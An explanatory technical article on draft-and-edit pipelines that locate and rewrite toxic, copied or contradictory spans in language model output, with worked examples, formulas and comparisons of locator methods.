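# Draft-and-edit pipelines for removing unwanted content from language model output

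## What a draft-and-edit pipeline does

A draft-and-edit pipeline removes unwanted content from a language model's output. The model writes a complete response, a separate program finds the words that make the response unacceptable, and an editing model replaces those words and leaves the rest alone. Whoever runs the system decides what counts as unwanted, such as an insult, a passage copied from a book, a statement that contradicts an earlier one, or a phrase that a company has banned. The idea comes from machine translation and research on changing the style of sentences, and researchers now apply it to the output of large language models.

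Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot about a purchase that went wrong and asks what to do. The model answers, "Your plan was idiotic, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." Nearly all of that sentence is useful to the customer, but the word "idiotic" is an insult.

### The five steps

The pipeline starts with a draft, which is the complete response before anything checks or changes it. A language model writes the draft from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written, and then picks one. After "Your plan was", for instance, it might give "idiotic" a probability of 0.83 and "risky" 0.17. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these next-token probabilities. In ordinary generation, the model can't go back and change a token,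 so after picking "idiotic" it can only continue, in this case with an acceptable clause about refunds.

The locator then marks the tokens that carry the unwanted content. It is often a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Suppose it gives "idiotic" a score of 0.96, "was" a score of 0.30 and everything else less than 0.10, and marks each token that scores above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it marks only "idiotic". At 0.25 it marks "was idiotic", so its precision (the share of marked tokens that are unwanted) falls to one half, while its recall (the share of unwanted tokens that it marks) stays at one. At 0.98 it marks nothing, and recall is zero. A threshold that is too high misses insults, and one that is too low marks useful text, which in the example sentence includes the number 30.

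The pipeline then deletes the marked span, a run of neighbouring tokens that it treats as one unit, and puts a mask in its place: "Your plan was ___, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." Stopping here would save computation, but it works badly. *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (Tran, Zhang and Soleymani, 2020) tested plain deletion on Reddit comments that contained profanity. The results had much more word overlap with the original comments than the paper's own rewrites did. But because people don't write sentences with missing words, average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 458 to 1,260.

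An editor then fills the gap. The editor can be a large language model instructed to replace the masked part, or a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Seeing both sides helps a great deal. The word "but" after the gap implies that something unfavourable came before it, so "risky" fits and "wonderful" does not. However, "stupid" also fits, so the context alone does not rule out unwanted words.

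So in the last step, a checker scores the whole edited text and decides whether to release it. If the text fails, the pipeline can try another edit, and if no edit passes, it returns a refusal. *LASER-EDIT*, by Son, Eom and colleagues, describes a current system in which one small energy model both locates the bad spans and decides when the result is good enough. An energy model gives a whole text a number, with lower numbers meaning a better fit to the constraint. The system repeats the locating and editing until the number drops below a threshold. Using one model for both jobs avoids training a second, but an insult that the model misses when locating bad spans will probably also pass the final check.

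### The ideal result

It helps to know what a perfect method would produce. Write *p(x)* for the probability that the original model gives to a response *x*. The ideal is a new distribution in which every unacceptable response has probability zero and all the others keep their proportions:

$$p_{new}(x) \propto p(x) \cdot 1[x \text{ is acceptable}]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, and "∝" means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) shows that this distribution is the closest to the original of all those that never produce an unwanted text. It is also the original model conditioned on the response being acceptable.

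Suppose a model can give only three responses to the customer. The last column of the table shows what happens if a pipeline leaves acceptable drafts alone and always changes "idiotic" to "risky".

| Response | Original model | Ideal | After editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your plan was idiotic, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Your plan was risky, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
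| "You can still get a refund within 30 days." | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the original model the plain answer is four times as likely as the "risky" one, and the ideal distribution keeps that ratio. Editing instead adds the insult's entire 0.5 probability to the "risky" answer, its nearest acceptable neighbour, so the model now comments on the customer's plan in most of its answers. Forbidding the token "idiotic" during writing gives the same 0.6 and 0.4, because the model has already written "Your plan was" when the ban takes effect. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) make this point about a ban on the word "bad", which always holds but does not produce the ideal distribution.

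The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions and is zero only when they match:

$$KL(p_{new} \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p_{new}(x) \log \frac{p_{new}(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here *q* is the distribution of texts a method actually produces. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the ideal is 0.69 for the untouched model and 0.33 for the edited one. Kim and colleagues prove that this divergence is always the sum of the distortion among acceptable texts and the negative logarithm of the share of outputs that are acceptable. The untouched model's 0.69 comes entirely from insults, while the edited model has no insults left and its 0.33 is all distortion. Any method for removing unwanted content can be measured on this scale, whether it works by editing, decoding rules or further training.

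We can sample exactly from the ideal distribution by discarding every unacceptable response and drawing again from the original model until one is acceptable. This takes two attempts on average in the example, but a thousand for a model that satisfies the constraint once in a thousand responses. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, no model that writes left to right at a practical speed can sample from the ideal distribution directly, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check). Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a guessed answer, and a rule that accepts only correct answers. A model that matched the ideal distribution would never write an unsolvable puzzle, so it would have to determine which puzzles are solvable before writing any answer.

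The ideal is a limited standard for editing. To reach 0.2 and 0.8 in the table, an editor would have to turn four out of five insulting drafts into the plain answer, dropping the remark about the plan altogether. This produces the right distribution, but it is an odd way to edit any single draft, where the goal is normally to keep as much of the meaning as possible. Content preservation, or how much of the draft's meaning survives the edit, therefore has to be measured separately, because a method can come close to the ideal distribution and still preserve content poorly, or the reverse. The ideal also assumes that acceptable texts can be told from unacceptable ones, but a working pipeline has only its checker's estimate of which are which.

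### Where the method came from

Correcting machine output after it is produced is an old idea in translation. In *Automated Postediting of Documents* (1994), Knight and Chander argued for correction modules separate from any one translation system, so that the same module could correct the output of many systems, or of people. Their own module inserted "a", "an" and "the" into English text that lacked them, as translations from Japanese often did. It received the text with the gaps already marked and chose each article from the noun phrase and two words on either side. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing "the" and about 95% for people who could read the full text.

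*Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing* (Simard, Goutte and Isabelle, 2007) describes a way to correct machine-translated job ads automatically. A Canadian government site employed up to 20 people full time to correct these translations, and the rule-based translation system kept making the same mistakes. The researchers trained a statistical translation system to "translate" the raw machine output into the corrected version. From French to English, the rule-based output needed 59 edits per hundred words. Translations the statistical system made directly from the French needed 44, and the rule-based output after automatic correction needed 41. The researchers also had the statistical system correct its own translations, with both stages trained on the same data, and gained essentially nothing. A second pass helps when it brings in something the first pass lacked, and this seems to apply to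 language models too.

The delete-and-refill step comes from work on changing the style of text. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) wanted to turn negative reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without training on pairs of matching sentences. They noticed that a sentence's sentiment often depends on only a few words. In "The chicken was delicious", only "delicious" has to change, and the remaining words help narrow down the replacement, since "bland" can describe chicken but "rude" is unlikely to. To find the words to delete, they counted how often each short phrase occurred in positive and negative reviews, added one to both counts and took the ratio. A phrase that appears 30 times in negative reviews and once in positive ones scores 31/2, or 15.5, just over the threshold of 15 that they set for Yelp reviews. Their best system then found a similar sentence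 with the opposite sentiment and used its sentiment words to generate a new sentence. Human raters judged an average of 34% of its outputs successful across three datasets, compared with 12% for the best earlier system.

Li and colleagues tested whether style is concentrated in a few words by asking people to reverse the sentiment of the same reviews by hand. On Yelp, people changed 72% of the words that the system had marked and kept 61% of the words that it had not. In a sample of the changes to unmarked words, most were to unimportant words or were paraphrases, and only 12% were to sentiment words that the system had missed, so the 61% figure is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears.

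A year later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mask and Infill*, used BERT, a masked language model, to fill the gaps. They trained it to take the desired sentiment as an extra input, but only 44% of the rewritten Yelp sentences had that sentiment. Adding a sentiment classifier to the training to penalise fillings with the wrong sentiment raised this to 97%. Without the classifier, BERT probably did poorly because the surrounding words still suggested what had been removed, which is also why "stupid" is such a natural filling in the refund sentence.

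Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, observed that a reader may prefer a polite version of a post to no post. Their system rewrote whole sentences, without a separate deletion step, and a classifier labelled more than 99% of the results inoffensive. But the system had also learned to replace swear words with "big", which produced sentences such as "life is so big cheap to some people". The researchers added that methods like theirs help only when the offence lies in particular words, not when someone uses ordinary words to insult.

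Tran and colleagues combined a list of 1,580 banned words with mask filling, a model that corrects clumsy results, and a final step that selects among candidates. Three judges rated outputs for 100 comments and found 46% of the rewrites free of banned words, faithful and grammatical, compared with 18% for the 2019 mask-and-infill method. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) call this family of methods "masking and reconstructing". The family also includes CondBERT, which *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) applies to Russian, and MaRCo, which Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) present in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*. Son and colleagues treat a language model's response as a faulty first translation and edit it to remove contradictions as well as toxicity.

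### A person's text, a model's draft, a model's weights

All of this work shares a vocabulary of locating, editing and detoxifying, and the words cover some quite different activities.

Much of the research above edits text that a person wrote, and this work continues. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system that tags toxic words from a multilingual word list and then has a model rewrite the sentence with special attention to the tags. When a person wrote the text, there is no *p(x)* to compare with, so the ideal distribution does not apply. Preserving what the person meant to say matters more than almost anything else.

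A model's draft differs from a user's comment because the model can always write another draft. Hallinan and colleagues point out that rewriting a given text means keeping its harmless meaning, whereas a model continuing a prompt only has to produce some harmless continuation. Success rates from comment rewriting therefore don't transfer directly to chatbot drafts. Drafts may be easier to fix, since the editor can see the original prompt, or harder, since they tend to be much longer than the comments of 5 to 20 words that Tran and colleagues used.

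Editing a model's weights changes the numbers inside the model, so that it behaves differently from then on. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) presents a method that locates a "toxic region" in the model, which is made up of parameters, whereas a pipeline's locator finds words. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) places such methods in a line of research on small, localised changes to what a model has learned. A draft-and-edit pipeline leaves the weights alone, so the same model may later call somebody else's plan idiotic, and the pipeline will have to catch it again.

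### Why edit at all

The operator of the shop's chatbot could have it refuse whenever the checker flags a draft. This is safe and takes almost no extra computation, but the customer doesn't learn about the 30 days.

Regenerating the whole response is the better alternative to editing, since repeated drawing gives exactly the ideal distribution, and when most drafts are acceptable there seems to be little reason to use anything more complex. It becomes less suitable when acceptable drafts are rare or several constraints apply at once. Son and colleagues note that a new response can break a rule the old one satisfied, and that a human reviewer must then read an entirely new text instead of a few changed words. When they required responses to be both non-toxic and logically consistent, their localised editing satisfied both constraints over 20 percentage points more often than asking a language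 model to revise the text without marked spans. This result supports locating the problem before editing, but it does not compare editing with regeneration.

Retraining addresses the cause and adds no processing to each response afterwards, but it requires access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) likewise notes that when a translation engine is a black box, the only option left is to correct its output. Retraining can also have side effects. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on detoxified text made a model worse at predicting text in general, and especially text that mentions minority groups. Ordinary fine-tuning also never reduces a token's probability to zero, as Kim and colleagues observe, so an operator who needs a guarantee still has to check the output.

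Editing suits drafts where the unwanted part is small and the rest is worth keeping. If the customer had asked for a poem mocking a colleague, the locator would mark nearly every line, and the editor would have to write a new poem.

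## Finding the tokens to delete

The locator limits how well the later steps can work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *XDetox*, measured this effect by replacing the locator in MaRCo, the detoxification system of Hallinan and colleagues, while keeping its method of filling the gaps. On a public set of toxic comments with an average toxicity score of 0.738, the new locator reduced the average score after editing from 0.294 to 0.200. The edited comments also shared more wording with the originals, probably because the new locator masked fewer harmless words.

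Methods for finding the tokens to delete differ mainly in what people must supply. A word list requires only the words, while training a tagger takes thousands of texts with the unwanted words marked. Several other methods require only a classifier that can score a whole text.

### Word lists and exact lookup

The simplest way to find the tokens to delete is to use a word list. The program converts each word of the draft to a standard form, so that "Idiotic" and "idiotic" match the same entry, and marks every word on the list. This is enough for a phrase that a company has banned. Insults are harder to find because, as Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) point out in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, there are many offensive words, and whether a word offends often depends on its context. Any sensible list would miss "Your plan belongs in the bin", and a list that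 includes "kill" would mark harmless advice to kill a frozen program.

Lookup also works for copied text. The operator cuts the protected books or articles into overlapping runs of, say, eight tokens and stores them in an index, which may be a Bloom filter (a compact index that never misses a stored run but occasionally reports one that isn't there). The locator then slides an eight-token window along the draft and marks every token in any run it finds in the index. A copied passage of 20 tokens contains 13 such runs. If the model changes only the tenth token, five runs still match, and together they cover the other 19 tokens. If the model changes every eighth token, no run matches and the locator marks nothing. Shorter runs would catch passages changed this way, but they would also match ordinary phrases such as "a refund within 30 days", which probably appears in thousands of documents.

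### Taggers trained on marked words

A tagger learns from texts in which people have marked the offending words, and then gives each token of a new text its own score. For their 2024 experiments on toxic replies, Zhang and colleagues adapted a program that normally finds the names of people and places, and trained it on online comments with marked toxic spans. It reached an F1 of 65.8 on the test comments and 59.5 on the validation comments. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, which papers give on a scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 100:

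$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A tagger with 65% precision and 65% recall has an F1 of 0.65. About a third of its marks are wrong, and it misses about a third of the bad words. This was normal at the time. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.640 as the best result from a conventional tagger, on a dataset with about 7,900 training comments.

Newer taggers do better on text that resembles their training data. *ToolHACE* (2026) covers errors that language models make in responses based on software tools. A two-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on examples from the same dataset located these errors with an F1 of 79.28.

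A tagger trained on one kind of text can do much worse on another. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) collects 6,461 model responses, from six kinds of task, in which people had marked the words that were wrong or unsupported by the evidence. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on RAGTruth, one of the collections in the benchmark, scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's question answering and 0.835 on its summaries. It scored only 0.354 on biographies, which were not in its training data. A tagger trained on forum comments is therefore likely to do worse on chatbot drafts.

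F1 also depends on how common the unwanted words are. Another tagger, PsiloQA, scored 0.547 on summaries in which 47% of the words were unsupported, but 0.072 on answers in which 4% were. Marking every word in those answers as unsupported would score about the same, 0.08, because precision would be 0.04 and recall would be 1.

### Working back from the score of a whole text

Most datasets label only whole texts, and a classifier trained on them gives each text a single score. Several methods work back from that score to find the words responsible for it.

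Leave-one-out masking hides one token at a time and measures how far the score falls. Suppose a classifier gives the refund sentence a toxicity score of 0.96. Hiding "idiotic" lowers the score to 0.08, while hiding "plan" lowers it only to 0.95, so the locator marks "idiotic". The method measures almost exactly how deleting a word would change the score. But it can fail when a text contains two insults. In "Your plan was stupid and idiotic", hiding either insult leaves the other, so the score hardly moves.

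Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating the procedure. Their program hides each token in turn, keeps the mask that lowers the probability of toxicity most, and then does the same to the masked text until the probability drops below 0.25. After each round it compares the masked text with the original and discards the result if their meanings begin to differ. In one of their examples, "another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer", the program masked "stupid" and "hateful" but left "clueless", presumably because the probability was already below 0.25.

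Gradient norms take much less computation, because one backward pass through the classifier scores every token. The classifier represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how quickly the text's score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Son and colleagues use the length of the gradient as the token's score:

$$g_t = \left\| \nabla_{e_t} E(y) \right\|_2$$

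Here *E(y)* is the energy of the text *y*, and *e_t* is the embedding of token *t*. The program marks every token that scores at or above the average for the text, up to a fixed limit (seven tokens for toxicity). If it marks part of a word, it marks the rest too. Suppose "idiotic" scores 2.1, "was" 0.6, "plan" 0.5 and the other 11 words 0.1 each. The average is 0.31, so the program marks "plan was idiotic". Some token is always at or above the average, so this rule marks something even in a polite text. The rule is safe only on drafts that a checker has already rejected, which is how Son and colleagues use it.

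Attention weights also take little compute to obtain. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token's representation draws on the other tokens in proportion to these weights. Classifiers such as BERT add a special token at the start of the text and compute the final score from its representation. The locator uses the weight this token gives each word, taking the largest value when a layer has several parallel sets of weights. These weights show where the classifier gathers information, but a word can receive a large weight and still have little effect on the score.

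Gradient and attention scores often land on scattered fragments instead of whole phrases. The problem is worst in Chinese, where most classifiers read one character at a time and a single character often has no clear meaning. Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, add a penalty during training whenever a harmless token's gradient comes too close to a toxic token's:

$$L = \text{average over all pairs } (i,j) \text{ of } \max(0,\; g_j - g_i + 1)$$

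Here *i* is a toxic token and *j* a harmless one. If "idiotic" has a gradient of 2.1 and "plan" has 0.5, the penalty is zero, but if the gradient of "idiotic" is only 1.2, the penalty is 0.3. To label the toxic words without hand annotation, the researchers took the high-scoring spans from an ordinary classifier and had a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct their boundaries. The full method also slightly improved the classification of whole texts, from 82.7% to 83.8% accuracy on one dataset.

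### Comparing two models or two labels

MaRCo's own locator uses two language models, one trained on toxic text and one on clean text, and marks the positions where their predictions differ most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the toxic model gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.8 and "risky" 0.2 for the gap in "Your plan was ___", while the clean model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence of the toxic model's prediction from the clean model's is 1.36. The two models probably agree on the gap in "within ___ days", so the divergence there is close to zero.

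This method needs no marked words, but if the models predict each position only from the surrounding words, "risky" in "Your plan was risky" gets the same score as "idiotic" in "Your plan was idiotic". The locator therefore finds places where people often put insults, whether or not this writer did. Lee and colleagues instead traced how much each token contributed to a toxicity classifier's decision, and this change produced the improvement from 0.294 to 0.200.

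Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, use a single model with two labels. Their LLaDA-Guard is a guard model, a classifier that decides whether a prompt or response is safe. Most guard models read the text and predict a one-word verdict. LLaDA-Guard works in the other direction, by measuring how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how probable if its label were "safe":

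$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. LLaDA-Guard cannot compute these probabilities exactly, so it estimates them. Given one of the labels, it masks a random 15% of the text's tokens and predicts them. It then sums the log probabilities it gave to the correct tokens and scales the sum up to the length of the text. By default, it does this three times for each label and averages the results.

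If "idiotic" has a probability of 0.2 under the "unsafe" label and 0.002 under the "safe" label, it adds log(100), or 4.6, to the score. If every other word is equally likely under both labels, the total is also 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% probability that the text is unsafe, assuming the two labels were equally likely to begin with. To locate the words responsible, the program hides each token in turn and computes the score again:

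$$\Delta_i = s(x) - s^{(-i)}(x)$$

The second term is the score with token *i* hidden. The tokens to replace are those with the largest differences. Each score takes six passes through the model at the default settings, so testing all 14 words of the refund sentence takes 84 more passes.

Lek and colleagues tested this locator by rewriting unsafe prompts. LLaDA-Guard masked the highest-ranked tokens and replaced them, conditioned on the "safe" label, and another guard model, Qwen3Guard, checked the result. These steps were repeated until Qwen3Guard accepted the prompt or the number of masked tokens reached a limit. At the highest limit, this method converted 60.7% of the unsafe prompts to safe ones, averaged over three datasets, compared with 53.0% when LLaDA-Guard's attention weights were used to choose the tokens. The difference was larger at the lowest limit, where the rates were 37.6%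 and 21.3%, so leave-one-out masking is especially useful when the editor may change very little.

Results varied widely around the average, with 99% of prompts converted on XSTest, 55% on ToxicChat and 17% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. XSTest consists of short prompts written for testing, in which a single word often determines whether the prompt is safe. All the rewritten texts were prompts, so the 60.7% is weak evidence of how often the method would repair a model's response. A conversion counted as successful even if it changed the meaning. For example, a prompt about the best ways "to cause the end of the world" became one about the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe".

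### Asking a large model to point

An operator can also prompt a large language model to list the offending words. Son and colleagues ask for the smallest spans whose change or deletion would make the text acceptable, copied exactly from the draft. A program then searches the draft for each span, which fails if the model has paraphrased it. To avoid this, He and colleagues have a model copy the whole text without the toxic words, and a program marks whatever is missing from the copy. This method scored 0.643 on the dataset where the conventional tagger scored 0.640, but if the model drops or changes any harmless words, the program will mark those too.

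In Huang and Lane's benchmark, GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for the task, had an overall F1 of 0.498, compared with 0.518 for the best trained tagger. But GPT-5 mini's results varied much less between tasks, and it did best on three of the six. A prompted model is therefore a reasonable first choice when an operator has no marked examples.

Adding examples to the prompt may not help. In *ToolHACE*, large models located errors fairly well from instructions alone, but their span scores dropped sharply when the prompt included worked examples. *ToxiTrace* notes that large models are better at finding the toxic words in a text already known to be toxic than at deciding whether a text is toxic. On one of its datasets, GPT-4o classified 74.5% of texts correctly without further training, compared with 82.7% for a much smaller trained classifier. It makes sense to have a small classifier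 pick out the bad drafts and send only those to the large model.

### Small energy models against large language models

Son and colleagues compared small energy models with large language models on three tasks that involved locating unwanted text. The first used 115 toxic passages generated by GPT-2 Large, in which two or three students had marked the toxic words. The second used 300 pairs of contradictory sentences, and the models had to find the words in the second sentence that conflicted with the first. The third used 300 self-contradictory sets of questions and answers about pictures. For example, one answer might be that there is no tree, and another that a tree is on the sidewalk. The models had to find the smallest group of answers whose removal would make the set consistent.

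The energy model for toxicity had 110 million parameters, and the one for contradictions had about 400 million. Both were trained to predict the share of people who would call a text acceptable, which is a finer measure than a yes-or-no label. The large models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Only GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. The table shows the energy models' results.

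| Task | Measure | Gradient | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic words | Recall | 0.753 | 0.743 |
| Contradictory words | Recall | 0.666 | 0.338 |
| Contradictory answers | Share of sets exactly right | 0.780 | 0.967 |

Qwen2.5-7B had a recall of 0.757 on toxic words, almost the same as the energy model's. The large models did somewhat better on contradictory words, while the energy model solved nearly all the sets of answers. GPT-5 mini was the only large model that did well on all three tasks, and it was slow. Son and colleagues report that the energy models were orders of magnitude faster.

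The difference between gradient and attention on toxic words is too small to matter, since the 115 passages contain about 330 toxic tokens and a gap of 0.01 is only about three tokens. But on contradictory words, attention finds only half as many as the gradient does. For sets of answers, the program has to combine the token scores within each answer, using either the mean or the median, and the table shows the better result. Attention scored 0.967 with the mean but only 0.443 with the median, so anyone using this method for a new constraint needs some marked examples to choose the settings.

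The experiment shows that a small model can match large ones at this job when it has training data for the constraint. It doesn't show how well large models could do. GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning to save money, and the five worked examples in every prompt may have lowered the scores if the pattern in *ToolHACE* holds for these tasks too.

### How many marks are right

Unwanted words are rare in most drafts, and this makes a locator's marks less reliable than its error rates suggest. Suppose that 50 tokens in 10,000 are unwanted, and that a locator has a recall of 0.75 and wrongly marks 1% of the acceptable tokens. Only about 27% of its marks are then right:

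$$\frac{0.75 \times 50}{0.75 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 9{,}950} = \frac{37.5}{137} \approx 0.27$$

For 90% of its marks to be correct at the same recall, the locator could wrongly mark only about 0.04% of acceptable tokens. An easier way to raise the share of correct marks is to run the locator only on drafts that a whole-text classifier has rejected. Suppose the 10,000 tokens make up 100 drafts of equal length, and all the unwanted ones are in 20 of them. If the classifier rejects exactly those 20, the locator's input contains only 1,950 acceptable tokens, and the share of correct marks rises to 66%.

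Misses also accumulate, because one remaining insult is enough to spoil a draft. If a locator catches each bad span with probability 0.753, and its misses are independent, it catches all three spans in a draft about 43% of the time (0.753³). With ten spans, the figure is 6%. These estimates are rough because Son and colleagues measured recall per word and misses are unlikely to be independent. A locator that doesn't recognize a slang term will miss it every time, so some drafts will keep every insult while others come out clean.

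Son and colleagues put recall before precision, arguing that an editor can restore a word that the locator marked unnecessarily but can't fix one that the locator missed. As evidence, they cite their results on toxic words. Their energy model had a precision of 0.492, compared with 0.561 for Qwen2.5-7B, yet edits based on its marks had a lower average toxicity, 0.109 compared with 0.137. The argument for recall is plausible, but this comparison does little to support it, because the energy model's recall was also slightly lower and so can't explain the better edits.

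Whether to put precision first also depends on which words the locator marks by mistake. If it marks "was" along with "idiotic", any competent editor will put "was" back. But if it marks "30" in "within 30 days", the editor may well write 14 and give the customer the wrong deadline. Precision should come first for numbers, names, dates, prices and words like "not", because the surrounding text rarely shows what they were.

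One way to handle both cases is to set the threshold according to the cost of each mistake. If a token is unwanted with probability *p*, leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and marking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false mark. Marking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If missing an insult is nine times as bad as a false mark, the threshold is 0.1, and the locator should mark "was", which scores 0.30. For a number, a false mark may be as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 0.5. The calculation assumes that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the token is unwanted, which is often untrue. For whole texts, Lek and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 9 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 14 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

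### Unwanted meaning that sits in no single word

Suppose the chatbot had written, "Your plan was about what I'd expect from you, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." The first half is an insult, but no word in it is offensive. A word list would miss it, and leave-one-out masking may show that no single word changes the score much. The gradient method always marks something, but the marked words may have little to do with the insult.

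*CANS* (2026), a paper on steering a model's behaviour through its neurons, includes a prompt for marking toxic spans that covers text with no isolated toxic expression. For such text, the prompt calls for marking a meaningful fragment of the context and labelling it "contextual". *CANS* adds that the words in the fragment are not necessarily toxic in themselves. A draft-and-edit pipeline could use the same label to tell its editor to rewrite the whole clause, since swapping one word would not remove the toxicity.

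Published recall figures probably overstate how well locators handle such text. Every passage in Son and colleagues' toxicity test had scored at least 0.5 on Perspective API, Google's public toxicity classifier. The instructions also told the students to leave a passage unmarked if they weren't sure it was toxic, and gave "privileged parasites" as an example of a doubtful phrase. The recall of 0.753 therefore applies mostly to toxicity that is easy to recognise.

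Contradictions are also difficult to handle because they involve two statements. "You can still get a refund within 30 days" is fine by itself but conflicts with "All sales are final" earlier in the same response. The locator can detect the conflict, but it needs the shop's policy to identify which statement is wrong. Looking for the smallest group of statements to remove, as in Son and colleagues' third task, favours the claim that the draft repeats most often, which may be a mistake.

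Marking whole sentences is often more reliable than marking words. In Huang and Lane's benchmark, GPT-5 mini's F1 rises from 0.498 for words to 0.691 for sentences. Part of the increase is automatic, because a locator gets credit for a sentence if it hits any part of it. Son and colleagues gave their language-model editor whole answers to fix in the question-and-answer sets, because marking individual words made the edits worse. But marking larger spans also sends more good text to the editor. In the refund example, the entire response is one sentence, so the editor could again change or remove the 30 days.

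### Misleading cues and unfair marks

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts, such as treating "kill" as a sign of danger wherever it appears. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard, one of the most accurate models on their other tests, wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless prompts, and a small version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, which fits the idea that a model relies less on single words when it has to account for the whole text. But Llama Guard 3, an ordinary guard model, flagged only 5%, though it was less accurate on the other tests.

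A customer's message can mislead a locator that reads it along with the draft. For example, an angry message could lead the locator to mark words in a polite reply. Lek and colleagues attached the same 250 safe responses first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. The share that WildGuard classified as unsafe rose by 31 percentage points, while the share for LLaDA-Guard rose by 6. Two guard models with separate instructions for judging prompts and responses showed almost no increase, so this problem seems fairly easy to fix.

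Shortcuts do more harm when the cue is the name of a group of people. If the training comments that mention gay people are often hateful, a classifier may learn to treat "gay" as toxic. Wang and colleagues cite Dixon and colleagues (2018) on classifiers that flag harmless mentions of protected groups, and Sap and colleagues (2019) on the same error with speech patterns associated with those groups. In a draft-and-edit pipeline, leave-one-out masking would show that hiding "gay" in "The hotel welcomes gay couples" lowers the toxicity score, and the editor might then write "The hotel welcomes all couples". The error is hard to notice because the new sentence reads well and passes the checker, and the customer doesn't see the more specific original.

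Automatic evaluation can even score this as a success if the classifier that measures toxicity has the same bias. Lee and colleagues suspected that Perspective API was biased, which is partly why they had people compare a sample of their edited texts with those of other systems.

As their main remedy, Wang and colleagues chose a classifier that Dixon and colleagues had trained on balanced data, where harmless mentions of protected groups offset the toxic ones. An operator can also test a locator by swapping one group's name for another in harmless sentences and checking whether the marks change. Dialect is harder to deal with because it shows up in grammar and spelling throughout a text, with no single word to balance or swap. Testing for dialect bias requires pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two dialects, written by people who speak both.

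## Deleting the span and refilling it with a masked language model

After the locator marks the unwanted tokens, the pipeline deletes them and an editor fills the gap. If the editor is a masked language model, the pipeline must specify how many tokens to predict and use something besides the surrounding text to keep the model from filling the gap with an insult that fits the context.

### How much to delete

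Language models split many words into tokens, so "idiotic" may become "idi" and "otic". If the pipeline deletes only "idi", the editor has to complete "Your plan was ___otic", which leaves few options except "exotic", "chaotic" or "robotic". Son and colleagues therefore extend every mark to the whole word.

Their program also joins adjacent marked tokens into one span, but it doesn't join marks that have an unmarked word between them. In "Your plan was stupid and idiotic", the word "and" stays, so the editor has to fill in two new adjectives. It might produce "risky and expensive", although nothing in the draft was about cost. If the pipeline joins marks across a gap of one word, the editor can replace all three words with "risky".

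The table shows how the width of the deleted span changes the refund sentence. The fillings are invented but plausible.

| Deleted text | What the editor receives | Possible filling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "idi" | "Your plan was ___otic, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." | "ex" |
| "idiotic" | "Your plan was ___, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." | "risky" or "stupid" |
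| "was idiotic" | "Your plan ___, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." | "failed" |
| "Your plan was idiotic, but" | "___ you can still get a refund within 30 days." | nothing |
| "idiotic, but you can still get a refund within 30 days" | "Your plan was ___." | "approved" |

A wider span removes more of the context that suggests an insult, but it also removes information the editor needs. "Your plan failed" is polite, but it makes a claim that wasn't in the draft. Deleting the whole opening clause works well because the rest is a complete sentence. In the last row, the editor's input no longer shows that the draft mentioned a refund.

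The best setting also depends on the texts. Lee and colleagues tried masking thresholds from 0 to 0.7 for their system, XDetox, to find the best balance between toxicity, fluency and content preservation. They chose 0.25 for two collections of subtly offensive remarks, 0.2 for hate speech and 0.15 for openly toxic comments. A lower threshold masks more words, so they masked most freely in the openly toxic comments.

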